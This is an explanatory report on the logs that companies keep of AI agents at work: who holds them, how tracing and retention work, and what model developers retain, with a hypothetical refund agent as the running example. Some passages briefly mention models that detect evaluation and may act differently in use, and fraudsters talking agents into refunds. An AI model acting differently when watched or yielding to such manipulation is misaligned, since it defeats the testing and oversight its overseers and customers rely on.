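# Company-held logs of AI use as an unshared safety record

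## Who builds, sells and runs an AI system, and who keeps its records

Company-held logs of AI use are the records that organisations keep of what their AI systems received, produced and did at work. The software around an AI system usually records much of this activity, including incoming requests, outgoing text, database searches, payments and error messages. Engineers keep these logs mostly to fix faults and watch costs, but the logs also contain the closest thing there is to an account of how AI systems behave, and misbehave, in everyday work.

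Companies share very little of what their logs record about AI use. The most detailed evidence of how AI agents behave at work is often held by businesses that have no duty to publish it and no particular reason to, while outside researchers rely on news stories, laboratory tests and whatever the companies choose to release. It is unclear whether anything could make this evidence available to outsiders, and in what form, given that the same logs are full of customers' names and trade secrets.

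The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a workable one. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. By this definition, a chatbot that can issue refunds is an agent, but one that only explains the returns policy is not.

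### One refund, five companies

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online kitchenware retailer gets more refund requests than its staff can answer, so it buys an AI refund agent from a software company. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The agent finds her order, checks it against the returns policy, instructs the payment system to return £40 and sends her an apology.

The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The software company is the system provider. It wrote the agent's standing instructions, the connections to the order database and the payment system, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes information between them. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the underlying language model. The system provider sends each request to a cloud host, which runs the model and returns the answer. *The Role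 of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives a real example of this split, in which Mistral developed the model Mistral Large and Microsoft hosts it on its Azure servers for other companies to build on. The retailer also pays an observability vendor, whose software collects the records of the agent's runs and lets staff search them.

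| Party | Part in the refund case | Records it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Training and test results; prompts and responses, if requests pass through its own service and it keeps them |
| Cloud host | Runs the model | Prompts and responses, with times and the account that sent them |
| System provider | Builds and sells the agent | Instructions, code and version history; its customers' runs, if the agent operates on its servers |
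| Deployer (the retailer) | Uses the agent to serve its customers | Orders, payments, complaints, corrections by staff; the agent's runs, if the product gives access to them |
| Observability vendor | Stores and analyses the runs | The linked steps of each run, as far as its clients send them |

A single company can fill several of these roles, and the more it fills, the more it sees. Stein and colleagues point out that OpenAI is the model developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. Anthropic says it can link the requests made through Claude Code, its own coding agent, and follow a piece of work from start to finish. With agents that other companies build on its models, it says it cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so it has to study each action in isolation. It also cannot tell whether the financial trades that the model orders go through. Similarly,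 in the refund case, a model developer might hold the instruction to pay £40 and never learn whether any money moved.

The retailer could also run a model itself, without a host. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with enough hardware can run those models privately. Stein and colleagues note that the hosts would then be small and scattered, making it hard to gather usage data at scale.

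The refund could go wrong if the order lookup times out and the agent, without seeing the order, refunds a £400 coffee machine that the customer happened to mention. The host would then hold a fluent exchange that ends in a well-formed refund instruction, and the retailer's ledger would contain one more refund among hundreds. The timeout would be in the system provider's error log, or perhaps with the observability vendor. The customer, having gained £400, may see no need to report the error.

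That example is invented, but practitioners describe similar problems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered views from workshops and earlier papers in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to one of those papers, developers, hosts and providers "have only partial information", and a workshop participant spoke of "information asymmetry in monitoring". *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a similar division in medicine, where product developers track the system's stability while hospitals and other adopting organisations check whether it is safe in the clinical workflow. It also warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

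### Logs and traces, and who can read them

Software engineers use "log" more narrowly than writers on AI safety tend to. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software runs, defines a log as a timestamped message from a component, which need not belong to any particular request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes all of an agent's inputs and outputs in the agent's activity log. The broader sense is more useful here, so "log" will mean any stored record of what an AI system received, produced or did.

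Separate log messages are hard to use because they usually lack context. A trace provides that context by linking the records of one run, from the first request through every model call and tool call to the result. Each step in a trace is called a span. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web page that loads through a gateway, a backend service and a database, with one span for each. For the refund agent, the top span covers the customer's whole request, with spans below it for the order lookup, the model calls and the payment. An engineer with the trace can see that the lookup failed before the wrong refund went out. Without it, she would have a timeout in one file and a refund in another, possibly with timestamps from clocks that don't match. How much text and detail a trace contains depends on how the deployer configures the recording.

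A company that logs every use of its AI system may still not know what happened in a particular case, and even if it does, nobody else may be able to investigate.

The record may not exist. Perhaps nobody switched on recording for payment calls, or the retailer deleted the records for the month in question. If an employee pastes a complaint into a personal chatbot account (a practice the industry calls shadow AI), her employer may have no record of it, although the chatbot's operator may have one.

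Zero data retention (ZDR) causes a lot of confusion about who holds records of AI use. Under a ZDR arrangement, the model developer does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions, but the retailer, the system provider and the observability vendor may each still have a full copy. Ezell and colleagues warn that thorough investigation of an incident may be impossible under ZDR. This is right if the investigator depends on the developer's logs, but too pessimistic if a deployer kept its own logs and the investigator can get them.

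A company that holds records of AI use may still be limited in what it can learn from them. Anthropic used automated classification to study a very large sample of its customers' tool calls, but privacy constraints prevented its researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. An observability vendor might store traces from twenty retailers that all use the same refund agent, which would put it in the best position to notice a shared fault. But it holds those traces for its clients, who expect it to keep them confidential. A university researcher has no access to such records and may not know they exist.

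### Failures, near misses and incidents

A failure is a run in which the system did something wrong or unauthorised, whether or not harm followed. An incident is an event that caused harm. If the refund agent misstates the returns deadline to a customer who doesn't intend to return anything, that is a failure but not an incident. If it sends one customer's home address to another, that is also an incident. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but was stopped, such as when the agent orders a £4,000 refund for the £40 kettle and a spending limit in the payment system blocks it. Misuse can also cause an incident, such as when a fraudster talks the agent into a string of refunds, even if every component worked as its maker intended.

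Official definitions also start from harm. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body, sets out terms it wants regulators to share. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", a wider category than near miss. Some cases are still hard to classify. The coffee machine refund arguably counts as harm to property, and a rude reply probably doesn't count at all. Rao and colleagues found that the ambiguity of the term "AI incident" adds to confusion about what to report and where.

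The choice between "incident" and "near miss" affects how much evidence there is to collect. A retailer that files only incidents could have an empty folder even if its agent fails every day and a spending limit blocks the worst failures. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on security reporting for agents, counts near misses as a valuable source of learning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on a study of safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as a separate design question. Most near misses involving AI agents are recorded only in the logs. A journalist may hear about a leaked address but is unlikely to hear about a payment that didn't go through.

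### What a safety record is for

A safety record is the accumulated evidence of how systems fail in use, in a form others can learn from. A large collection of logs is not in itself a safety record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists obstacles to tracking AI use, including the protection of privacy and the lack of good tools for turning collected data into insight about impacts.

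The most basic use of such a record is to estimate how often things go wrong. Fifty bad refunds are alarming if the agent handled a hundred requests, but much less so if it handled a million. Public collections of AI incidents don't include the total number of requests. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their cases from news articles, as Ezell and colleagues explain, so they can establish that a kind of failure happens but not how often. A deployer's logs also include the runs where nothing went wrong. Even then, the accuracy of the rate depends on how success is defined. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) asks under what conditions data that a working system produces as a byproduct can support claims about how well it performs. If the refund software marks a run as successful whenever the customer's ticket closes, the bad refund for the coffee machine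 counts as a success. Someone would have to match the traces against the order database to find the error. Stein and colleagues argue for this kind of matching, linking data on how people use an application to data on incidents and impacts. In the refund case, the two may well belong to different companies.

Finding the cause of an incident takes more detail than counting incidents. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that normally uses a customer's order history to give good personalized advice. Sometimes a limit on requests blocks its access to the order system, and it gives generic advice instead. From the conversation alone, this looks like a weak model. A log of the tool calls points to the request limit, which is easier to fix than a model.

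A company that finds a fault could also warn others. The software company sold the same refund agent to other retailers, and other products run on the same model, so the fault may be in all of them. If it is in the model, only the developer can remove it at the source. Rao and colleagues report that a workshop participant asked how to share incidents across the industry "to collectively improve", and they describe the arrangements for sharing information up and down the supply chain as immature.

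Lastly, a safety record would help check the tests that developers and system providers run before release. Most of these tests take place in controlled settings. Rao and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, that real users do things no test includes, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in use. Agents make the problem worse because they combine tools, data sources and other agents while they run. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that the conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after deployment as comparing real-world outcomes with earlier risk analyses, and includes agents' activity logs in the material for it. Without that comparison, a developer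 who predicted a low rate of wrong payments from its tests cannot know whether the rate was low in the shops.

Most of these benefits go to someone other than the company with the logs. The retailer can repair its own refund agent, or cancel the contract, without telling anyone. A public account would mainly help its competitors and the software's other buyers, while only the retailer would be embarrassed. Model developers are in a similar position, and Ezell and colleagues judge that they have poor incentives to share some of what they find in their own systems. Even when companies do disclose information, the public may see little of it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that reviewed how 13 organisations document the impacts of their models, observes that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly direct information into non-public channels. A confidential report may help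 a regulator understand refund agents, but another retailer about to buy the same agent will not see it.

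## How deployers and observability vendors record an agent's work

An AI agent produces a useful record of its work only if somebody sets one up. An engineer has to add instrumentation, which is code that reports each step as it happens. Someone also has to decide where the reports go, what to remove from them and how long to keep them. For the refund agent, the system provider makes some of these decisions when it writes the software, and the retailer makes others when it sets up monitoring. Both usually do this long before anything goes wrong.

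### From the agent's code to the vendor's screen

Instrumentation can take very little work. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows how one line of Python can make a program emit a span for every call to OpenAI's models. Some toolkits need even less. Grafana (2026), which sells monitoring software, notes that OpenAI's Agents SDK has built-in tracing of model output, tool calls and handoffs between agents.

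The one line covers calls to the model, but the refund happens outside those calls. An agent's tools often run as ordinary functions in the application's code, where automatic instrumentation may miss them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, shared rules for recording what AI software does, therefore encourages developers to instrument tool calls by hand. If the refund agent's developers did not do this, the trace would contain the model's request to pay £40 but no span for the payment.

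A company can also record model calls without changing the agent's code, by sending them through a gateway, which is a server between its applications and the models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a 2026 report by a monitoring company on its customers' systems, recommends gateways for another reason. It found that more than 70% of organisations used three or more models, and a gateway can route requests among them. An investigator could find the order details in a gateway's log, because the agent passes the result of each lookup back to the model, but the log would not record code that ran between two model calls.

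The spans then often go to a collector, a program that receives them from many parts of a company's software and can filter, shorten or drop them before it forwards the rest. The spans end up in a backend, which stores them, assembles them into traces and displays them. The backend may be an observability vendor's service, but OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates tracing with a free viewer that runs on the developer's own computer. Many backends also score the agent's answers, often by using a second language model, known as a judge, to grade them.

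### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record

A backend can interpret a span only if it recognises the names of the fields. According to *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a question on the forum of Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, Vercel's AI toolkit stored the prompt under `ai.prompt.messages`, while OpenTelemetry's name for it is `gen_ai.input.messages`. Other companies' monitoring tools therefore needed a custom adapter to extract the prompts and answers. Anyone comparing logs from several retailers would have the same problem with every new format.

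OpenTelemetry's conventions require software to record the type of operation and the provider for each model call, plus the type of error if the call fails. They recommend recording the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) going in and out, and the reason the model stopped. Recording the text itself is opt-in. This text includes the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the messages, the model's replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls.

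Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions records no message content by default. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that the text is sensitive, often large, and possibly subject to privacy rules. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, let software capture prompts and answers as long as users could turn the capture off.

A deployer that does want the text can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best for settings such as testing before release. In production, where volumes are large or the data is sensitive, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference on each span. The retailer's engineers could then examine timings and errors without being able to read customers' complaints.

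OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are not finished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Two companies can claim to follow OpenTelemetry and still record different fields.

Vendors' own software doesn't always use the cautious default. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* says that its development kits capture system prompts and messages as they are, and suggests that clients filter out sensitive data before sending it. Grafana's ready-made integrations for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, however, send only metadata, such as the model, token counts and tool names. Under the default settings, Grafana would hold the full text of a complaint about a kettle but not what the retailer's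 programmers asked their coding agents.

### A refund to the wrong customer

Suppose Anna Reid writes to the retailer that her kettle arrived cracked. Another customer, Alan Reid, recently bought the same kettle, and the agent refunds him instead. The table shows a simplified trace of this run. The right-hand column contains the text that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

| Step | Metadata | Content (opt-in) |
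|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 7.4 seconds; no error | |
| Model call 1 | Model requested: `shop-model`; model that answered: `shop-model-0814`; 1,180 tokens in, 31 out; no error | System prompt: refund damaged items up to £100, after confirming that the order belongs to the customer. Message: "My kettle arrived cracked. Anna Reid". Output: a request to look up kettle orders under "Reid" |
| Tool call: `find_order` | 0.4 seconds; no error | Arguments: surname Reid, item kettle. Result: order 5120, Alan Reid; order 5207, Anna Reid |
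| Model call 2 | Same model; 1,262 tokens in, 28 out; no error | Output: a request to refund £40 on order 5120 |
| Tool call: `issue_refund` | 0.9 seconds; no error | Arguments: order 5120, £40. Result: refund accepted |
| Model call 3 | Same model; 1,301 tokens in, 36 out; no error | Output: an apology to Anna, with the news that her £40 is on its way |
| Evaluation by a judge model | Helpfulness: 5 out of 5; label: pass | |

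An engineer with both columns could find the fault in a minute or two. The search tool returned two orders, and the model picked the first without checking the name, although its instructions required the check. She might make the tool search by customer account instead of surname. She would also know which version of the model made the mistake, which matters because a general model name can point to different versions over time.

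From the metadata alone, the run would look healthy to her. Nothing timed out, the token counts are ordinary, and the judge gave full marks. The judge was working correctly, because its task was to grade helpfulness and the reply to Anna was polite and clear. A judge given the tool results and instructed to check who received the money could have caught the error. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* provides standard fields for an evaluation's name, score, label and explanation, but the deployer has to choose what to evaluate.

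Running the complaint through the agent again may not help. Google Cloud's *Observability for AI agent developers* points out that agents' behaviour is not deterministic. The model might well pick Anna's order the second time, and the engineer would conclude that nothing was wrong.

### How evidence gets lost

The retailer could switch on content capture and still lose the evidence of Anna's missing refund.

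**Success codes.** Under the conventions, software fills in the error field only if an operation ended in an error. The payment system treated paying Alan as a successful operation. Error rates, including the best published ones, therefore don't measure how often agents did the wrong thing. Datadog found that 5% of its customers' model-call spans reported an error in February 2026, and that 60% of those errors came from exceeding rate limits, the caps on how much a customer can send to a model in a given time. In March the error rate was 2%, and rate limits caused almost a third of the errors. These figures are useful for planning capacity.

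**Sampling.** Companies with many runs often keep only a sample of the traces to save money. If the software decides at the start of a run (head sampling), it has no information about how the run will end. The fields that OpenTelemetry says should be available for this decision describe things like the operation, the model and the server, none of which distinguish Anna's run from any other. If the retailer keeps one trace in ten at random and the agent refunds the wrong person three times in a month, the chance that the retailer keeps none of those three traces is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The software can instead wait until the run has finished and keep the traces of interest, typically the slow ones and those with errors (tail sampling). That works well for timeouts but not for Anna's refund, which was quick and raised no error. A deployer can reduce the problem by storing message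 content separately, since OpenTelemetry recommends that the code for uploading it should run whether or not the sampler keeps the span.

**Redaction.** Removing personal data protects customers, and the conventions let deployers filter or shorten messages before storing them. But if the retailer's filter replaces every name with "NAME", the stored search result lists two orders from NAME, and the agent refunds one of them to NAME, who had complained. The trace still looks complete but no longer shows the mistake. A filter that gave each person a consistent code, such as "customer 1" and "customer 2", would hide the names and preserve the error. Shortening long messages can also hide the mistake if the relevant order was near the end of the list.

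**Missing links.** If the refund agent passes the payment to a second agent, each program has to forward an identifier so that the backend can join their spans into one trace. Otherwise the retailer gets two unconnected traces, perhaps in two companies' systems. Most agents are still simpler than this. In Datadog's data, 59% of requests to agent applications involved a single service call, and only 18% involved three or more. The problem will grow as companies connect more agents and tools. OpenTelemetry has conventions for carrying the identifier across the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, but Wang cautions that some MCP implementations don't follow them.

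Retention periods can be short, so even a perfect trace may be deleted before anyone wants it. The periods are quite different in Datadog's *Data Retention Periods*, Langfuse's *Data Retention*, and the documentation of Grafana and LangChain, the company behind the observability service LangSmith.

| Service | How long it keeps traces by default | Other periods | What can outlast the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
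| Grafana | 30 days for conversations | 14 days to 1 year, on request | Related metrics and technical traces, which have their own retention periods |
| LangSmith | 14 days | Up to 180 days on its cloud service, for new traces | Some metadata, indefinitely; examples saved to datasets |
| Langfuse | No automatic deletion | Any period of at least 3 days | Examples saved to datasets |
| Datadog | 15 days in production | 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the plan | Datasets, for 3 years |

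If Anna waited three weeks for her money before complaining, the trace would be gone from LangSmith and Datadog under the default settings. Grafana would have it for another nine days. Langfuse might have it for years, but Langfuse notes that customers on its cheaper cloud plans can view only the last 30 or 90 days of data, although it doesn't delete the rest. LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* (2026) says the company's support team can't restore an expired trace.

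Privacy law and cost both encourage short retention. LangChain says many privacy rules require companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and it charges more for keeping traces longer. In a LangChain tutorial on controlling costs, upgrades to longer retention made up most of a two-week bill of nearly $8,000. LangSmith can extend retention automatically when an evaluator scores a trace or a rule matches it, on the theory that these traces are more interesting. This suits debugging, but it favours failures the deployer already thought to look for. If the retailer had set a rule to save runs with low helpfulness scores, Anna's run would still have expired on schedule.

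Vendors' limits can cut off a record while the agent is still running. LangSmith accepts at most 25,000 steps in a single trace and rejects any after that. Few refunds will reach this limit, but an agent that works for days or gets stuck in a loop might, and its record would then lack the final steps, where the damage may be. LangSmith also rejects data when a customer exceeds its hourly limits, although its software can retry.

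Deployers can also delete the evidence. LangChain lets customers delete up to 1,000 chosen traces in one request, and most such deletions become permanent within six hours. Companies need this ability when their own customers ask them to erase data, but the deployer also has the most to lose from an embarrassing trace and can usually delete it.

### What a complete trace still lacks

Even if the retailer avoids all of these problems and keeps every word that went into and out of the model, it won't know why the model chose Alan's order.

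Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often withhold the raw text from customers or return only a summary, so deployers can't record the original. Google Cloud says that telemetry captures an agent's reasoning steps, while Wang states that agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning, but they are probably talking about different things. A trace can show that the agent looked up an order, made a plan, and then issued a refund, and it can include any explanation the model put in its reply. It doesn't include reasoning that stayed on the developer's servers.

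The difference matters for the refund because the model may have overlooked the second order, or it may have noticed both and guessed that Alan and Anna lived together. A clearer search result might fix an oversight, but a guess calls for a stricter instruction or a check in the payment code that no model can bypass. The raw reasoning might indicate which happened, but it would not be conclusive, since a model's written reasoning does not always match what drove its answer.

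The deployer also usually lacks the results of the developer's own safety checks. Developers run classifiers, programs that look for signs of misuse, on the requests they receive. The retailer may notice if the model refuses a request or the service blocks one, but it will not normally learn how a message scored or whether the developer flagged it for review. OpenTelemetry has no standard field for these results on a model-call span. If a fraudster spent a week talking the agent into refunds, the developer might hold ten warnings about him that did not appear in the retailer's records of the same conversations.

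In principle, an investigator could combine the developer's and deployer's records, but zero data retention (ZDR) removes much of the developer's, so the investigator has to rely on the deployer's. If the retailer left content capture off, the full exchange may no longer exist anywhere within seconds of Anna receiving her apology. Even if the retailer captured everything it could, the raw reasoning may be lost, though the conversation survives. A company can reasonably choose both ZDR and OpenTelemetry's default of not recording content to protect its customers, but together these choices leave only a few token counts.

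### What vendors do with the traces they hold

Observability vendors hold data from many deployers, so what they are allowed to do with it matters. When a LangSmith trace expires, LangChain deletes its inputs and outputs but may keep some metadata indefinitely for analytics and billing. A year later, LangChain could still tell how many calls the refund agent made, but not what they were about.

Grafana stores conversations in the client's own area, under its standard data processing agreements. If the client uses a judge model, Grafana sends it the content to score, which can include messages, prompts and tool calls. When Grafana operates the judge, the model provider keeps none of this content, but scoring for clients outside the US and the EU may happen in another region. When the client picks its own judge provider, that provider may also hold a copy of Anna's complaint.

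A vendor's contract with each client determines whether the vendor may do more with the text, such as train a model on it or show it to a researcher. The public documentation of these four services mostly covers storage, deletion and price, and describes no way for outside researchers to get access to the traces.

Outsiders do get aggregate statistics. Datadog's report is more informative than a survey because it draws on what customers' systems did, not what people said. Datadog describes the sample as more than a thousand customers in its introduction but as thousands of companies in its notes on method. It acknowledges that its customers are more serious about software infrastructure, and keener on cloud services, than companies in general. It also sells the monitoring that the report recommends. The dataset is still large. Datadog counted nearly 8.4 million rate-limit errors in March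 2026. If those were almost a third of all errors, and errors were 2% of model calls, the dataset covers more than a billion calls for that month.

Datadog worked from metrics and metadata. It estimated that system prompts made up 69% of input tokens by counting characters and dividing by four, so that it would not have to ingest sensitive text. A vendor can evidently publish findings across many companies' agents without exposing any one of them. But this method only counts failures that have an error code. To find wrong refunds, a vendor would have to analyse the content, or get clients to agree on what counts as wrong and run evaluations that check for it.

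LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 respondents over two weeks in November and December 2025. 89% said they had some form of observability for their agents, and 62% said they could inspect individual steps and tool calls. Among respondents with agents in production, 71.5% said they could inspect steps and tool calls, so more than a quarter of that group could not have opened the trace of Anna's refund and examined the lookup. Only 37.3% of all respondents evaluated their agents' work in live use.

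The typical company probably records less than this. People who answer a survey by a maker of agent tools are likely to be unusually keen on agents, 63% of these respondents worked in technology, and LangChain promotes LangSmith at the end of the results. Survey results can also vary widely with the choice of respondents and definitions. LangChain found that 57% of respondents had agents in production, while another vendor's survey, Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), found 95 out of 1,837, or about 5%.

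The companies holding the traces can also be sold. In January 2026 the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse. Orrick's *Open-source LLM Observability* (2026), an announcement by Langfuse's law firm, said that more than 2,000 organisations paid for Langfuse and that 63 of the Fortune 500 used it. Langfuse (2026) told users that nothing would change immediately and that they could still run the software on their own servers. Langfuse already stored its data using ClickHouse's database software (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the sale changed the company's ownership more than its technology. In April, Cisco announced plans to buy Galileo, another observability vendor.

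The sale of Langfuse doesn't change who holds the traces if a retailer runs the software on its own servers. But a retailer using the cloud service entrusted its customers' conversations to a small specialist company that now belongs to a larger one.

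## What model developers can and cannot see of business use

The retailer's observability vendor has a copy of Anna Reid's complaint, and the model's developer may have one too. Model developers promise not to train on business customers' data by default, but they may still receive and store it. If the refund agent uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's ordinary API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model), the developer can keep the complaint, the two orders and the refund instruction for up to 30 days. Under other arrangements, it might keep them for years or not at all.

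### Permission to process, retain, review and train

A deployer can give a developer four permissions. The first is to process Anna's message, which the developer must do to answer it. The other three are to retain the message afterwards, let the developer's employees review it, and train a model on it.

These permissions are separate. *Zero data retention*, a customer guide from the French developer Mistral, describes separate controls for retention and training, so a customer can opt out of training and still leave its prompts on Mistral's servers. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it logs the same data to look for abuse. Under an arrangement called Private Retention, it stores a customer's content in encrypted logs and bars people from reading it unless the law requires them to.

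Software can still scan text that employees are not allowed to read, and a developer can keep the results after the text is gone. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

Research doesn't fall clearly under any of the four permissions. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company may anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics if the contract permits, and may then keep it for longer. Data from a customer that has refused training could therefore still be used in a published study.

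### What reaches the developer by each route

The table gives the main terms as of autumn 2026. The rows for Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry cover only Anthropic's Claude models and are based on Anthropic's description of those services.

| Route | What the model developer keeps | Human review | Use in training | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Possible | Only if the customer agrees | Anthropic keeps flagged content for up to 2 years and safety scores for up to 7; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
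| Enterprise chat product | Whole conversations, until the customer deletes them or its chosen period ends | Possible | Not by default (OpenAI's terms of 8 January 2026) | Flagged content and legal duties |
| ZDR | No prompts or responses once the model has answered | Only of content that falls under an exception | Not by default | Flagged content; legal duties; features that need storage; since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models |
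| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing; Amazon keeps some content for up to 30 days | By Amazon's staff, for certain models | The developer receives nothing to train on | In June 2026, two Claude models required sharing with Anthropic |
| Google Cloud | Nothing; since 9 June 2026, content from Anthropic's most capable models stays with Google for 30 days | Under Google's terms | Under Google's terms | Under Google's terms |
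| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic handles the data, as with its own API | As with the API | As with the API | Customers with ZDR need a separate subscription for the most capable models |
| Model on the customer's own machines | Nothing | None | None | Anything the customer chooses to send |

Anthropic's pages are slightly inconsistent about data retention for the ordinary API. *API and data retention*, written for programmers, states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, while in its privacy centre Anthropic promises to delete inputs and outputs within 30 days. The table uses the privacy centre's figure because it is more specific, and because customers would have little reason to apply for ZDR if Anthropic kept nothing by default.

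Enterprise chat products leave developers with much more data than the API does. Anthropic keeps its enterprise customers' data, including whole conversations, indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise customers decide how long it keeps their data. If the retailer's staff discussed the refund problem in Claude, Anthropic could still have their discussion years after it deleted the agent's requests. When a user clicks the thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the data that goes with that feedback for five years.

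Developers can still store some customer data under ZDR. Anthropic does not block ZDR customers from using features that need storage, but ZDR does not cover that use. Files from code that the model runs on Anthropic's servers can stay there for up to 30 days, and flagged content can be kept for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. It can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its Private Safety Processing keeps ZDR in place and runs automated checks on storage that the customer controls.

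The largest exception began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic started requiring 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, even for customers with ZDR. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, each of which may look harmless alone, in the hope that one works. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when a safety system flags something, and a log that they can't alter records every access.

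Developers receive nothing from a model that runs on the customer's own hardware, but they may receive a lot from a program that runs there. Mistral offers a command-line tool that runs on the user's machine and calls Mistral's API for every answer. Anthropic stores transcripts of some sessions run on employees' machines. It keeps them for six years by default, as part of the records it makes available to organisations for compliance. Employers who are told that a tool "runs locally" therefore still need to find out where the model runs.

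### Amazon Bedrock and its four modes

Bedrock is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that sells access to models from several developers. AWS runs the models in accounts that the developers cannot enter, so a retailer that uses Claude through Bedrock doesn't send its requests to Anthropic. AWS customers can also buy the Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data. A retailer that says it uses "Claude on AWS" could mean either service.

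In an April 2026 version of its rules on abuse, AWS described its checks on Bedrock as fully automated, with no human access to inputs or outputs. In June it added Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which customers could use only if they chose a setting called `provider_data_share`. Under that setting, AWS shared prompts and responses with Anthropic for up to 30 days. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that the models had been available for three days when Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, citing a US export control directive.

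Fable 5 is back on Bedrock under different terms. AWS's *Data retention* now lists four modes, from the least permissive to the most:

| Mode | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores nothing |
| `default` | AWS follows the model's own policy, and may store content for safety checks |
| `aws_review` | AWS may store content, and its staff may read it if the model's developer requires human review |
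| `provider_data_share` (legacy) | The name suggests sharing with the developer, but AWS now treats it like `aws_review` |

The customer's mode sets the maximum retention allowed, and each model has a minimum it requires. If the retailer chooses `none` and calls Fable 5, AWS refuses the request. If it chooses `aws_review` and calls Claude Opus 4.8, which requires no retention, AWS stores nothing. An investigator therefore has to know both the setting and the model to tell whether a log exists. The old name `provider_data_share` could also mislead her, because a retailer whose account still shows it is not sharing anything with Anthropic today.

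AWS's pages differ on how much its staff may read. Under its retention guide, AWS may review any Fable 5 request, but *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions human review only for traffic that a classifier has flagged. Customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep zero data retention for these models until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, but not the open-weight gpt-oss models, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically.

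With Bedrock, therefore, the model's developer could fix a fault, but AWS might have the evidence of it. AWS keeps the logs to detect abuse and has no obvious reason to search them for poor refund decisions.

### Why retained requests give a partial view

A developer can learn a lot from a retained API request. When the refund agent makes its second model call, it typically sends its standing instructions, Anna's message and the order search results together. The developer would then have both orders and the model's choice of the wrong one in a single record. One of its engineers could diagnose the mistake as quickly as the retailer's own engineer, if she had a reason to open that record and permission to read it.

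She probably has neither. Developers keep these logs mainly to enforce their usage policies, and paying £40 to the wrong customer called Reid does not breach them. Anna's later emails would give her a reason, but they go to the retailer, as does the correction when a member of staff finally pays the right customer. The developer also sees only the part of the order database that the agent passed to the model. If the search tool had not returned Anna's order, the request would contain only one order from a customer called Reid, and the refund would look reasonable.

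The developer receives the model calls for Anna's refund as separate requests, mixed with those for every other customer complaining at the time, so they are hard to join. Overlapping text may help to match them, but there is less overlap if the agent trims the conversation to save money or hands the payment to a second agent. If the retailer uses another company's model to write the apology, the developer never receives that last request.

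The retailer could attach a user identifier to each request. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* leaves this choice to the customer, and asks customers who do so to scramble the identifier cryptographically to protect users' privacy. The identifier would distinguish people but not tasks, so Anna's messages about her broken kettle and her question about a toaster the next morning would carry the same one.

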